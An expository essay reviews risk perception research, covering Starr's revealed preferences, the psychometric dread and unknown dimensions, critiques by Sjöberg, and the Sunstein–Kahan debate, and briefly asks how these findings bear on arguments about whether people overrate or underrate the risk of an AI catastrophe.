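# Do people overestimate new and dreaded dangers? Risk perception research and its bearing on AI risk

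## What does risk perception research study?

Risk perception research studies how likely people think a harm is, how much it frightens them, and what they want governments to do about it. It took shape in the United States around 1970, when engineers and officials could not understand why so many people opposed technologies that specialists rated as safe, especially nuclear power. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein set out an agenda for the field in the early 1980s. They asked what people mean when they call something risky, how accurate public judgments are, whether experts run into the same difficulties when hard evidence runs out, and whether lay people are always the ones who are wrong when the two groups disagree. These questions mattered politically because many observers at the time thought the public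 was pursuing a "zero-risk society" and threatening the country's political and economic stability by doing so.

### Hazards and risks

A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, such as nuclear power or smoking. The probability of the harm is the chance that it happens over a stated period or amount of exposure. Its severity is how bad it would be, which analysts often count in deaths. Assessed risk is an analyst's estimate that combines the two, in the simplest case by multiplying them. For example, a dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a collapse that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a stretch of road on which ten people die every year.

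Assessed risk is still an estimate. For road accidents, analysts can base it on a long record of deaths. For a dam that has never failed or a technology nobody has built yet, they have to reason from models and partial analogies, and use judgment where those fall short.

Perceived risk is how risky people say a hazard is, which can differ from both the assessed risk and their own estimate of the deaths it causes. Slovic and colleagues report that experts' risk ratings closely track technical estimates of annual deaths. Lay people give figures somewhat like the technical ones when asked to estimate annual deaths, but their risk ratings also depend on other things, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Someone may therefore rate a dam as riskier than a road while agreeing that both have the same expected death toll.

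### Three things "overestimating a danger" can mean

The complaint that people overestimate some danger sounds like a single claim, but it can mean at least three things.

In the plainest sense, people overestimate a danger when they give it a probability or frequency higher than the true one. For example, someone who puts the chance of an accident at 2 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 1,000 has overestimated it.

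Overweighting, by contrast, means acting as if an outcome were more probable than one believes, or has been told, it is. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis distinguishes overestimation, which occurs when a person forms a belief about how likely a rare event is, from overweighting, which occurs when the person uses that belief to make a decision. The classic evidence for overweighting comes from gambles in which the experimenter states the odds, so participants don't have them wrong. People typically prefer a 0.001 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, and they also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. The average win or loss in each gamble is exactly $5, so these preferences suggest that people treat the rare outcome as if it were more likely than stated.

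Overestimation and overweighting can also occur together. In Barberis's example, a person judges the probability of an event to be 0.002 when it is really 0.001, then gives the event even more weight than 0.002 when making a decision. Barberis calls overestimation a mistake but is less sure that overweighting is one.

The last meaning is worry, or demand for regulation, above what the death toll would suggest. A person can know the probability of harm and act on it soberly, yet still worry more or vote for stricter rules than the expected deaths would seem to justify. Whether the death toll is the right standard for worry and regulation is disputed, but psychologists can still measure this kind of concern on its own by asking people how risky a hazard is now, how risky it ought to be and how strictly the government should regulate it.

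Flying and driving show how easily the three can differ. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* uses federal data to put the 2023 death rate for US passengers at 0.003 per 100 million miles by air and 0.53 in cars and trucks. On a thousand-mile journey, the chance of dying is therefore roughly 1 in 30 million by air and 1 in 190,000 by road. The air rate varies widely from year to year because large crashes are rare. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, none of the 321 people who died in US civil aviation in 2024 died in an accident involving a scheduled commercial airline. On 29 January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people (Gigafact, 2025). That is fewer than die on US roads in an average day. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* (2026) put motor-vehicle deaths in the first half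 of 2026 at 18,460, or about 100 a day.

Public opinion does not reflect a gap of that size. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), a survey from the week after the collision, found that about six in ten Americans called plane travel safe and about six in ten called car travel safe. A month later, CBS News' *Most Americans say flying is safe, particularly those who do it often* (2025) found that seven in ten called flying safe and a larger majority called driving safe. Some respondents must therefore have called driving safe but not flying, which gets the order backwards. They seem to overestimate the danger of flying or underestimate the danger of driving, though "very or somewhat safe" is not a numerical estimate of risk.

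People can consider an activity safe and still become more worried about it. The travel site The Points Guy commissioned a Harris Poll of 2,092 American adults in the weeks after the Washington collision. InsideHook's *If You’re Feeling Nervous About Flying Right Now, You’re Not Alone* reports that 72% agreed that air travel was safe and 65% said recent events had made them more concerned about flying, so at least 37% must have said both. Some 36% said their concern had led them to change travel plans. But nervousness does not always change people's plans. In a later YouGov survey, The Points Guy (2026) found that 46% of flyers were more nervous because of recent safety incidents, but of the respondents who knew about the incidents, only 3% were cancelling trips and 13% were choosing another form of transport.

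The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the same split in himself. He flew about a week after the attacks of September 2001, believing the probability of danger to be very low, but had a "pretty miserable" night beforehand. He was worried, but there is no sign in his account that he overestimated the danger, or that he overweighted it, since he took the flight.

A traveller who knows both death rates might still drive a thousand miles. Overestimation cannot explain that choice. The traveller may be overweighting the tiny chance of a crash, giving it more influence on the decision than its probability warrants. Or the traveller may weigh the odds correctly and accept a more dangerous journey to avoid a miserable night. An observer who saw only the choice to drive could not tell these explanations apart, or rule out that the traveller had the death rates wrong. Barberis makes the same point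 about insurance, finance and gambling, where nearly every pattern that economists attribute to overweighting could also come from mistaken beliefs. Distinguishing the two requires data on what people believe, which are hard to get.

### "How safe is safe enough?"

Researchers usually date the field to 1969, when, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr examined how safe a technology has to be before society will accept it. Starr looked for the answer in accident statistics rather than asking people, because he assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction. Economists call this the method of revealed preference because it infers what people want from what they do.

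Starr estimated the risk of death from several common activities and their benefit per person in dollars, then plotted risk against benefit. He drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. On both curves, risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as deadly and still be accepted. Starr concluded from the gap between the curves that the public would accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives, that brought the same benefit.

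The figure became famous, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the same data and could not reproduce Starr's curves. For voluntary activities, a power of 1.8 fitted better than a power of 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. (Popular summaries sometimes give driving as Starr's example of a voluntary risk, but it was on the involuntary curve.) Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's place on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points implied roughly a sixth power. The two new curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant, and Otway and Cohen judged any single number for it speculative.

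The estimates of benefit were no more reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income might be lost without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They argued that a reasonable change of assumption could move a point a long way, not that their own figure was right. They accepted that choice and personal control matter to people. They added that Starr had hedged his numbers, but later writers treated them almost as laws of behaviour.

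A deeper objection was that accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was when they took it up, or whether they were satisfied with the balance of risks and benefits. Starr had recognised that public psychology could disturb the pattern in the data, and the psychologists who followed him studied that effect.

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave people a questionnaire about the risks and benefits of a range of activities and technologies, and many others repeated the exercise. According to Slovic and colleagues, the answers did not support Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, because people thought the current risk of most activities was unacceptably high. The answers did support his claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial.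 Voluntariness was one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness, the state of knowledge and the potential for catastrophe. Later studies condensed most of these qualities into two dimensions, called dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, frightening, catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risk covers those that seem new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood.

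### Two arguments about AI

Those two dimensions are the main reason why a literature about reactors and food preservatives turns up in debates about artificial intelligence. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems cause death or damage on a vast scale, would be new, and in most descriptions it involves a loss of human control. One argument takes these features as grounds for discounting the alarm:

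1. People inflate threats that are new, uncontrollable and dreaded.
2. An AI catastrophe is a threat of that kind.
3. So people should discount alarm about an AI catastrophe.

Its first premise is older and more general than the present debate. *Risk Within Reason*, for instance, criticizes society for giving too much weight to salient but improbable risks and to the hard-to-estimate risks of frontier technologies, while putting too little effort into managing the dangers of cars and diet.

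The opposite argument also begins with a tendency of the human mind:

1. People neglect catastrophes that they have never experienced.
2. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.
3. So people probably underrate the risk from AI.

The usual example here is the 2008 financial crisis. Barberis notes that in the years before it, most people seem to have thought such a severe meltdown highly improbable.

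Both arguments assume that novelty matters, but in one it causes alarm and in the other complacency. Their opening premises can both be true, since people may overestimate some rare dangers and neglect others. Barberis suggests that both errors could come from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Plane crashes come to mind easily because they get heavy news coverage and leave vivid images. In 2006, hardly anyone could recall an economy like that year's falling into a full-blown crisis.

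"Inflate" and "neglect" are also ambiguous. Saying that people inflate the danger of an AI catastrophe may mean that they overestimate its probability, give a small probability too much weight in their decisions, or worry about it more than the expected deaths would suggest. "Neglect" can mean the reverse of any of these. Evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, an experiment on gambles with stated odds can show how people weigh a probability of 0.001, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

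## What makes a hazard feel risky?

Slovic and his colleagues developed a method they called the psychometric paradigm. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, such as how well science understands the danger or how many people it could kill at once, and then look for a few dimensions that account for the ratings. Slovic and his colleagues hoped that classifying hazards this way would explain why people are extremely averse to some and indifferent to others, and help predict how people would react to new ones.

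### From ratings to a map

The 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues covered 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, skiing and food colouring. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. Those who judged risk ranked the items from least to most risky, considering the chance of dying from each. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

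Participants then rated every item on nine seven-point scales. The table shows these scales and the average ratings for three of the hazards from a 2013 repeat of the study, reported in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016).

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Vaccinations | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
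| Timing of the harm | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Control by skill or diligence | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
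| Dread | people stay calm | gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The next step is to average the ratings across participants. In the 2013 study, 75 participants each gave 270 ratings (30 hazards on nine scales), or about 20,000 in total. Averaging reduces these to 270 numbers, one for each hazard on each scale, and removes any disagreement between participants.

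The researchers then check which scales rise and fall together across the 30 hazards. They measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if two scales rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In 2013 the correlation between catastrophic potential and dread was 0.68, so people tended to dread the hazards that could kill many people at once. Involuntary hazards tended to be uncontrollable, and hazards poorly known to the people exposed tended to be poorly known to science too.

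The nine scales overlap so much that factor analysis can summarize them with fewer variables, called factors. If someone measured the height, arm length, leg length and shoe size of a hundred people, for example, most of the variation would reflect overall size, even though nobody had measured size directly. Factor analysis first finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for as much of the difference between hazards as possible. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining difference, and so on until another factor would add little.

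A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares across all nine scales gives the factor's share of the total variation. In 2013 the squares for the first factor added up to 4.23, so it accounted for 4.23/9, or 47%, of the total. The second factor accounted for 37%, and a third would have added only 6%.

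Researchers name each factor by choosing a label that seems to fit the scales with the largest loadings on it. Fischhoff and colleagues first called unknown risk "technological risk" and dread risk "severity".

Each hazard has a score on each factor, so researchers can plot the hazards on a map. The best-known map, in Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, shows 81 hazards rated on 18 characteristics. Nuclear reactor accidents score very high on dread and are also on the unknown side. DNA technology, then still new, is near the top of the unknown axis but evokes less dread than reactor accidents. Vaccines are low on dread and slightly towards the unknown side, while bicycles are low on both.

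The layout depends partly on the scales researchers supply. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Johnson and Tversky, who asked people how similar pairs of hazards were instead of giving them qualities to rate. People judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. In another study, people judged nuclear power similar to other electric power, perhaps because both produce electricity. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map" of hazards.

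### Why dread matters most

Dread predicts what people think of a hazard better than the other dimension does. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

In *Rating the Risks*, the same three psychologists compared League members with students and with members of the Active Club, a group of business and professional people. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club members ranked it eighth. All the groups still gave it similar ratings on the nine scales, seeing it as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded.

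Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, combined with participants' own estimates of deaths in a normal and a disastrous year, predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly. But this does not show that dread causes people to see a hazard as risky. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues that people probably dread a thing because they think it is risky. He criticizes the psychometric researchers for inferring causes from correlations. Asking whether people feel "great dread" about a hazard is also not very different from asking how risky it seems, so it is not surprising that the answers match closely.

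### The same 30 hazards in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the original list and almost all the original wording. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 for a questionnaire that took about an hour and a half. They dropped eight people who had not read the instructions, which left 75 participants. Only 33 rated risk, and the other 42 rated benefits.

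The order of the hazards hardly changed in 35 years. The rank correlation between the 1978 and 2013 risk ratings was 0.83, where 1 means the two orders are identical. In 2013, handguns had the highest average rating at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while food colouring, food preservatives and contraceptives had the lowest at 17 each. This is good evidence that average risk ratings are stable, especially since the 1978 raters came from one civic organisation in one state and the 2013 raters came from across the country.

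The same two dimensions also appeared in 2013, with some changes. The unknown factor accounted for 47% of the variation, down from 59% in 1978, and the dread factor for 37%, up from 21%. Lack of control had moved from the unknown factor to the dread factor, and voluntariness was divided evenly between the two.

Some hazards had also changed position since 1978. Nuclear power, an outlier on both dimensions then, now ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk. Commercial aviation had dropped on dread but still ranked second. Vaccinations had risen on both dimensions. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest reasons for these changes, such as fewer air accidents and public arguments about vaccines. They warn, however, that both samples were too small for a quantitative comparison and that their study cannot show what caused any change.

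The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety did not replicate. Fischhoff and colleagues asked whether each activity was acceptably safe and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. In 1978 people tended to want larger reductions in risk for activities they rated as riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 30 activities. People also said an activity should be safer in 26% of judgments, down from 50%.

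Some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe, however. Participants who had rated risk wanted skiing to be about twelve times safer, but wanted almost no change for handguns and none for smoking. Participants may have misunderstood this part of the questionnaire, which pilot testers had found demanding. The missing correlation is therefore only weak evidence that people no longer want the risks they fear most to be reduced.

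### Does newness make a hazard seem riskier?

Newness is one of the scales behind the unknown dimension. The factor analysis shows that newness goes together with qualities such as delayed harm and lack of knowledge. It doesn't show whether hazards with those qualities seem riskier, so it doesn't support the common conclusion that a technology frightens the public simply by being new.

Fox-Glassman and Weber tested this by using the two factors to predict perceived risk. Dread raised it, as expected, but the unknown factor lowered it by about the same amount, so the hazards that seemed riskiest were dreaded and well known. Together, the two factors explained 60% of the variation in the hazards' average risk ratings.

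They also ran a regression on all nine scales at once to estimate how perceived risk changes with each scale if the other eight stay the same. Each step towards "new" on the seven-point scale went with an increase of 14.4 points in perceived risk, on a measure where the average ratings ran from 17 to 77.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people's risk ratings rise by ten points for each step of deadliness and five for each step of newness. An old, deadly activity with 6 for deadliness and 1 for newness gets 65 points. A new, mild one with 2 for deadliness and 5 for newness gets 45. In a list of hazards like these two, the newer ones will seem less risky on average, even though newness always adds to the score. The effect of newness is visible only when comparing equally deadly hazards.

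The real list had much the same problem. The seven items people rated as newest were nuclear power, food colouring, pesticides, food preservatives, vaccinations, antibiotics and contraceptives. All except nuclear power had below-average risk ratings. People rated smoking, fire fighting, police work and handguns as old and high in risk. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's published averages, newness and perceived risk have a simple correlation of about −0.28, so newer activities seemed slightly less risky. Without nuclear power, the correlation is about −0.48. The unknown factor reflects this pattern because it combines newness with delayed harm and a low chance of death.

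The regression is meant to separate newness from those other qualities, but a list of 30 hazards provides little data for doing so. Newness had a correlation of 0.86 with how little the people exposed to a hazard knew about it. To tell the two apart, researchers need hazards that are new but well understood, or old but poorly understood, and the list had few of either. With nine scales and only 30 averages, one unusual item such as nuclear power may also have a large effect on the result.

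In the same regression, each step towards more control went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, although the usual claim is that people fear what they cannot control. One possible explanation comes from Sjöberg, who found that people rate most risks as larger for others than for themselves, especially risks they think a person can control. The gap is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. When a questionnaire does not specify whose risk to rate, people seem to rate the risk to others, so they may give a high score to something they believe they could handle safely themselves. The estimate for control may instead be unreliable, in which case the estimate for newness could be too. Dread, the best predictor in most of this research, had no clear effect of its own once the other eight scales were held constant.

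Newness mattered even less in older evidence, where its correlation with perceived risk was only 0.05 in 1978. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (Sjöberg, 2006) reviewed several decades of research and concluded that newness matters little. In Sjöberg's spring 1999 survey of a representative sample of Swedes, for example, 40% of respondents avoided e-mail and the internet altogether and many worried about viruses and credit-card fraud, yet attitudes to computers were very positive.

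These studies therefore give little support to the claim that people inflate a danger just because it is new, but they do not rule it out. Even nuclear power, the item rated newest in 2013, scored near the middle of the scale between new and old, so the list is weak evidence about reactions to a technology that hardly anyone has used. If newness does raise risk ratings, that alone would not show that people overestimate the probability of harm, since people who know little about a new hazard may have good reason to rate it as riskier.

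### Why averages look so orderly

Participants often disagreed about how risky the hazards were. Kendall's coefficient of concordance measures agreement between people's rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For perceived risk, the coefficient was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013.

Sjöberg's best-known criticism is that averaging ratings hides how much people disagree and makes the psychometric model look far more powerful than it is. One person is cautious about everything, another misreads a scale, and a third has a cousin who works at a reactor. These differences affect individual answers but largely cancel out in the average, leaving a smooth pattern that a simple model can fit. Sjöberg says the model explains about 20% of the variance in individual ratings, "not 60 or more". Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives a similar figure,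 and a lower one, perhaps 15%, for how far people tolerate a risk or want it reduced.

Other researchers found more support for the model than these figures suggest. *Exploring the Psychometric Paradigm* surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, England, and analysed their answers both as averages and person by person. Some of the strong correlations between scales disappeared at the individual level, and people differed both in how risky they thought a hazard was and in how they described it. But the general relationship between a hazard's qualities and its perceived risk remained. Sjöberg was unimpressed by such defences. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?* (2002), he reviewed two recent papers and objected that one had a very small convenience sample and the other a very low response rate. He added that both had drawn optimistic conclusions despite finding the same low levels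 of explained variance as earlier work.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agreed that averaging inflates the relationships. But they pointed out that most of the critical studies had switched both from averaged to individual ratings and from comparing hazards to comparing people. The original researchers wanted to know why reactors seem riskier than bicycles, while many later researchers asked why one person thinks reactors are riskier than another person does. A model could do well on the first question and badly on the second, so it was unclear how much of the drop in explanatory power came from using individual data. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reported that the usual factors explained more about individual participants than researchers had thought.

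Averages are reasonable data for the original question, and the nine scales predict them very well. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, many times more than the early studies covered. They fitted their model to some of the hazards and tested it on others, and the nine scales explained 82% of the differences in average perceived risk. Adding data on the words that people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, so the scales miss something, part of which has to do with feelings.

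Sjöberg thinks they also leave out the sense that a technology tampers with nature. In some of his data, that sense explained much of what other researchers had attributed to dread. It may also be why someone who accepts an expert's account of a nuclear waste site still objects to building it.

The number of dimensions is less certain than their power to predict perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues found one strong dimension, which combined dread and fatality and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and one of the knowledge scales were at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second, so the second was not a clean measure of how unknown a hazard is. Early researchers may have found two main dimensions partly because they used short lists of hazards.

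*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used surveys of the American public about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences formed a dread dimension, and lack of knowledge among the public and among scientists belonged to the unknown dimension. Lack of control and involuntary exposure were less consistent, and formed a separate third factor in two of the four cases.

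This result does not directly contradict the 1978 map, because a factor analysis of opinions about one disease has to compare people rather than hazards. But control and voluntariness had already shifted between the 1978 and 2013 studies, which compared the same 30 hazards. How lack of control relates to the rest of risk perception seems to depend on which hazards people are judging.

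## Is a dreaded hazard misjudged, or judged by other standards?

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people rate dreaded hazards as very risky because they misjudge the number of deaths. That did not explain the ratings for nuclear power, since people who ranked it as the greatest risk also thought it killed very few people in a normal year.

### Deaths in an average year and in a disastrous one

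The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, though the estimates for power plants relied on uncertain inferences. Experts' risk ratings correlated closely with these estimates, while lay people's ratings correlated only moderately.

Lay people also estimated how many deaths each hazard would cause in an average year, and how many times higher that number would be if next year were disastrous. Multiplying the two gives their estimate of deaths in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000.

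The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, gave very different figures. It estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against one in a given year, with 100 reactors running, were about 2,000,000 to 1. "Prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same deaths. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that disaster potential explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's low annual toll and its high risk rating. It explained less about the other hazards on the list, where disasters play only a small part.

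Experts and lay groups rated nuclear power similarly on the nine qualities, but none of these qualities predicted how risky the experts thought a hazard was. The experts apparently agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but didn't factor this into their risk ratings. This is the study's best evidence that the two groups used different standards.

The groups may still have disagreed about the facts, because "average year" is ambiguous. Suppose someone expects 20 deaths in an ordinary year and a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000. That person could truthfully answer "20", since 99 years in 100 would look like that, even though they expect a long-run average of about 1,020 deaths a year. Experts who also answer "20" but think the accident practically impossible would expect a long-run average about fifty times lower.

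The disaster question could not settle this, because it asked how bad the disastrous year would be, not how likely it was. At the Reactor Safety Study's odds, an accident that killed 100,000 people, thirty times the official figure, would add only 0.05 expected deaths a year. Someone who accepted those odds could not justify much alarm by the expected toll. But many opponents of nuclear power did not accept them, and they could have been wrong about the facts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes and would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people.

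Lay people don't ignore ordinary deaths either. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed a larger set of data from Slovic's group, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards. They dropped six items, such as terrorism and warfare, and used regression to find which qualities predicted the average ratings of the other 84. Threat to future generations was the best predictor of perceived risk, followed by people's own estimates of annual deaths. A rise of one standard deviation in estimated deaths went with a rise of 0.37 standard deviations in perceived risk, but only 0.05 in dread.

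People felt more dread about hazards with greater catastrophic potential, but across the whole list they did not rate those hazards as riskier. Smoking and drinking may explain this, since people rated both as very risky and neither kills many people at once. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that people gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed or thought economically useful. They concluded that a risk rating is partly a judgment of whether something leaves people better or worse off overall, so it is not simply an estimate of harm.

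### The case for following the experts

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reviews Slovic's collected papers and draws a lesson that Slovic does not. Sunstein takes the papers to show that ordinary people deal poorly with risk and that sensible policymakers should generally follow the science. He writes that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk."

The review opens with a comparison the US Environmental Protection Agency made in the late 1980s between the public's health concerns and those of its experts. Radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites were among the public's five greatest concerns, but the experts ranked none of the three high. Indoor radon and indoor air pollution came last among the public's concerns, and the experts ranked both high. The agency noted that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's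 list.

This gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants regulation to follow public concern, because money spent on a small danger can't be spent on a larger one. It is also hard to believe that the public ranked radon last because of considered values, since many people had probably heard little about it. Sunstein attributes much of the gap to the availability heuristic and to errors about how many people different hazards kill. His remedy is to give more power to experts who are insulated from politics and who weigh the costs and benefits of regulation.

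Sunstein calls this view technocratic and the opposing view populist. A populist thinks that a democratic government should respond to what its citizens fear. Sunstein's example is Joe Biden, then a senator, who said at Stephen Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994 that Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear power but feared nuclear power more. Biden called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" for political scientists to assume that people would change their values if they only saw the cost-benefit analysis.

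### What a death toll leaves out

Slovic's position is closer to Biden's, though it doesn't require the public to be right about the facts. According to Sunstein, Slovic sees a "rival rationality" in lay judgments that deserves respect alongside that of experts. A death toll doesn't show whether the victims agreed to the danger, whether the people who bear it also benefit, or whether it will fall on future generations. Someone who wants stricter rules for a reactor than for a ski slope may accept every published figure and also give weight to consent and fairness.

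Averages also hide the form a loss would take. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues mention a calculation that each take-off or landing in an airliner shortens life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes. Many people find this figure bewildering, because nearly all passengers lose nothing and a very few lose decades. Similarly, patients facing surgery for lung cancer were as concerned about dying during the operation as about its effect on their life expectancy. Slovic and colleagues wanted summaries of risk to include the probability and size of extreme losses as well as the average.

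The researchers did not claim that the public had the better estimate of nuclear risk. Vivid images of nuclear war could make a reactor disaster seem more probable than it was, while engineers could fail to imagine some of the ways a system might break down. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did little to settle the disagreement, because some people took it as proof that a catastrophe was possible and others as proof that the safety systems worked.

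### Cultural cognition

Slovic's account explains why people worry more about reactors than ski slopes, but it explains less about why some people fear reactors and others don't. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a critique of Sunstein's later book on risk, attributes such differences to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's picture of a good society. The idea comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in the early 1980s that people attend to dangers when doing so supports their preferred way of life. Researchers usually place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

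Legal scholar Dan Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* contrasts three models of how people judge risk. A "rational weigher" adds up costs and benefits, and any emotion comes afterwards. An "irrational weigher" relies on emotion instead of that calculation and so makes predictable mistakes. Kahan describes Sunstein's model this way. A "cultural evaluator" responds to what it would mean for their values if society treated an activity as dangerous, and emotion helps them perceive that meaning.

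Kahan argues that the third model fits who fears what. Egalitarians tend to worry about pollution and new technology, which fits their suspicion of commerce as a source of inequality. Individualists tend to dismiss those dangers and worry that gun control will leave law-abiding people defenceless. News of a school shooting can therefore make egalitarians and communitarians more worried about guns, and hierarchical and individualistic people more worried about rules that kept school staff from carrying them. If vivid news simply inflated fear, we would expect it to push everyone in the same direction.

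An experiment on nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, tested the second model against the third. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. If feeling is a substitute for knowledge, it should matter less as people learn more. Kahan predicted that it would matter more, because people need some information before they can tell what a technology means for their values, and the results supported this prediction. But better-informed people might also have used what they learned to defend a first impression, so the experiment does not show that their judgments were sound.

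Sjöberg and other critics of cultural explanations have also argued that measures of worldview account for only a small part of the differences in risk perception between people.

### "Values" or "blunders"?

In his reply, *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) accepts that culture affects what people fear, but argues that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits on people's information and reasoning), not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and their moral commitments influence what they accept as fact, but neither process makes a belief about the number of deaths more accurate. If an egalitarian and an individualist disagree about whether a waste site will leak, at least one of them is mistaken.

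Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews pervade the judgments of experts as well as the public, and that a commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular views as mere failures of reasoning. They and their colleagues had already argued that expert cost-benefit analysis removes factual errors from the law but also cuts it off from popular ideas of a good society. They had conceded, though, that this separation might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, because opposing groups may avoid a bitter fight over whose values the state endorses when officials discuss regulation in the neutral language of costs and benefits. In the blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan wrote that economic arguments may quietly help avoid such fights in many areas of law.

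Sunstein is more convincing about the facts, but his critics have a good point about what regulation is for. One way to separate the two issues is to ask whether a person would keep the same view if the facts changed. Among opponents of stricter gun control in one of Kahan's surveys, 87% agreed that the government would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if doing so greatly reduced crime. That position doesn't depend on an estimate of deaths, so correcting the estimate would not refute it. But if someone opposes a reactor because they think it will probably kill 100,000 people, evidence can count against that forecast.

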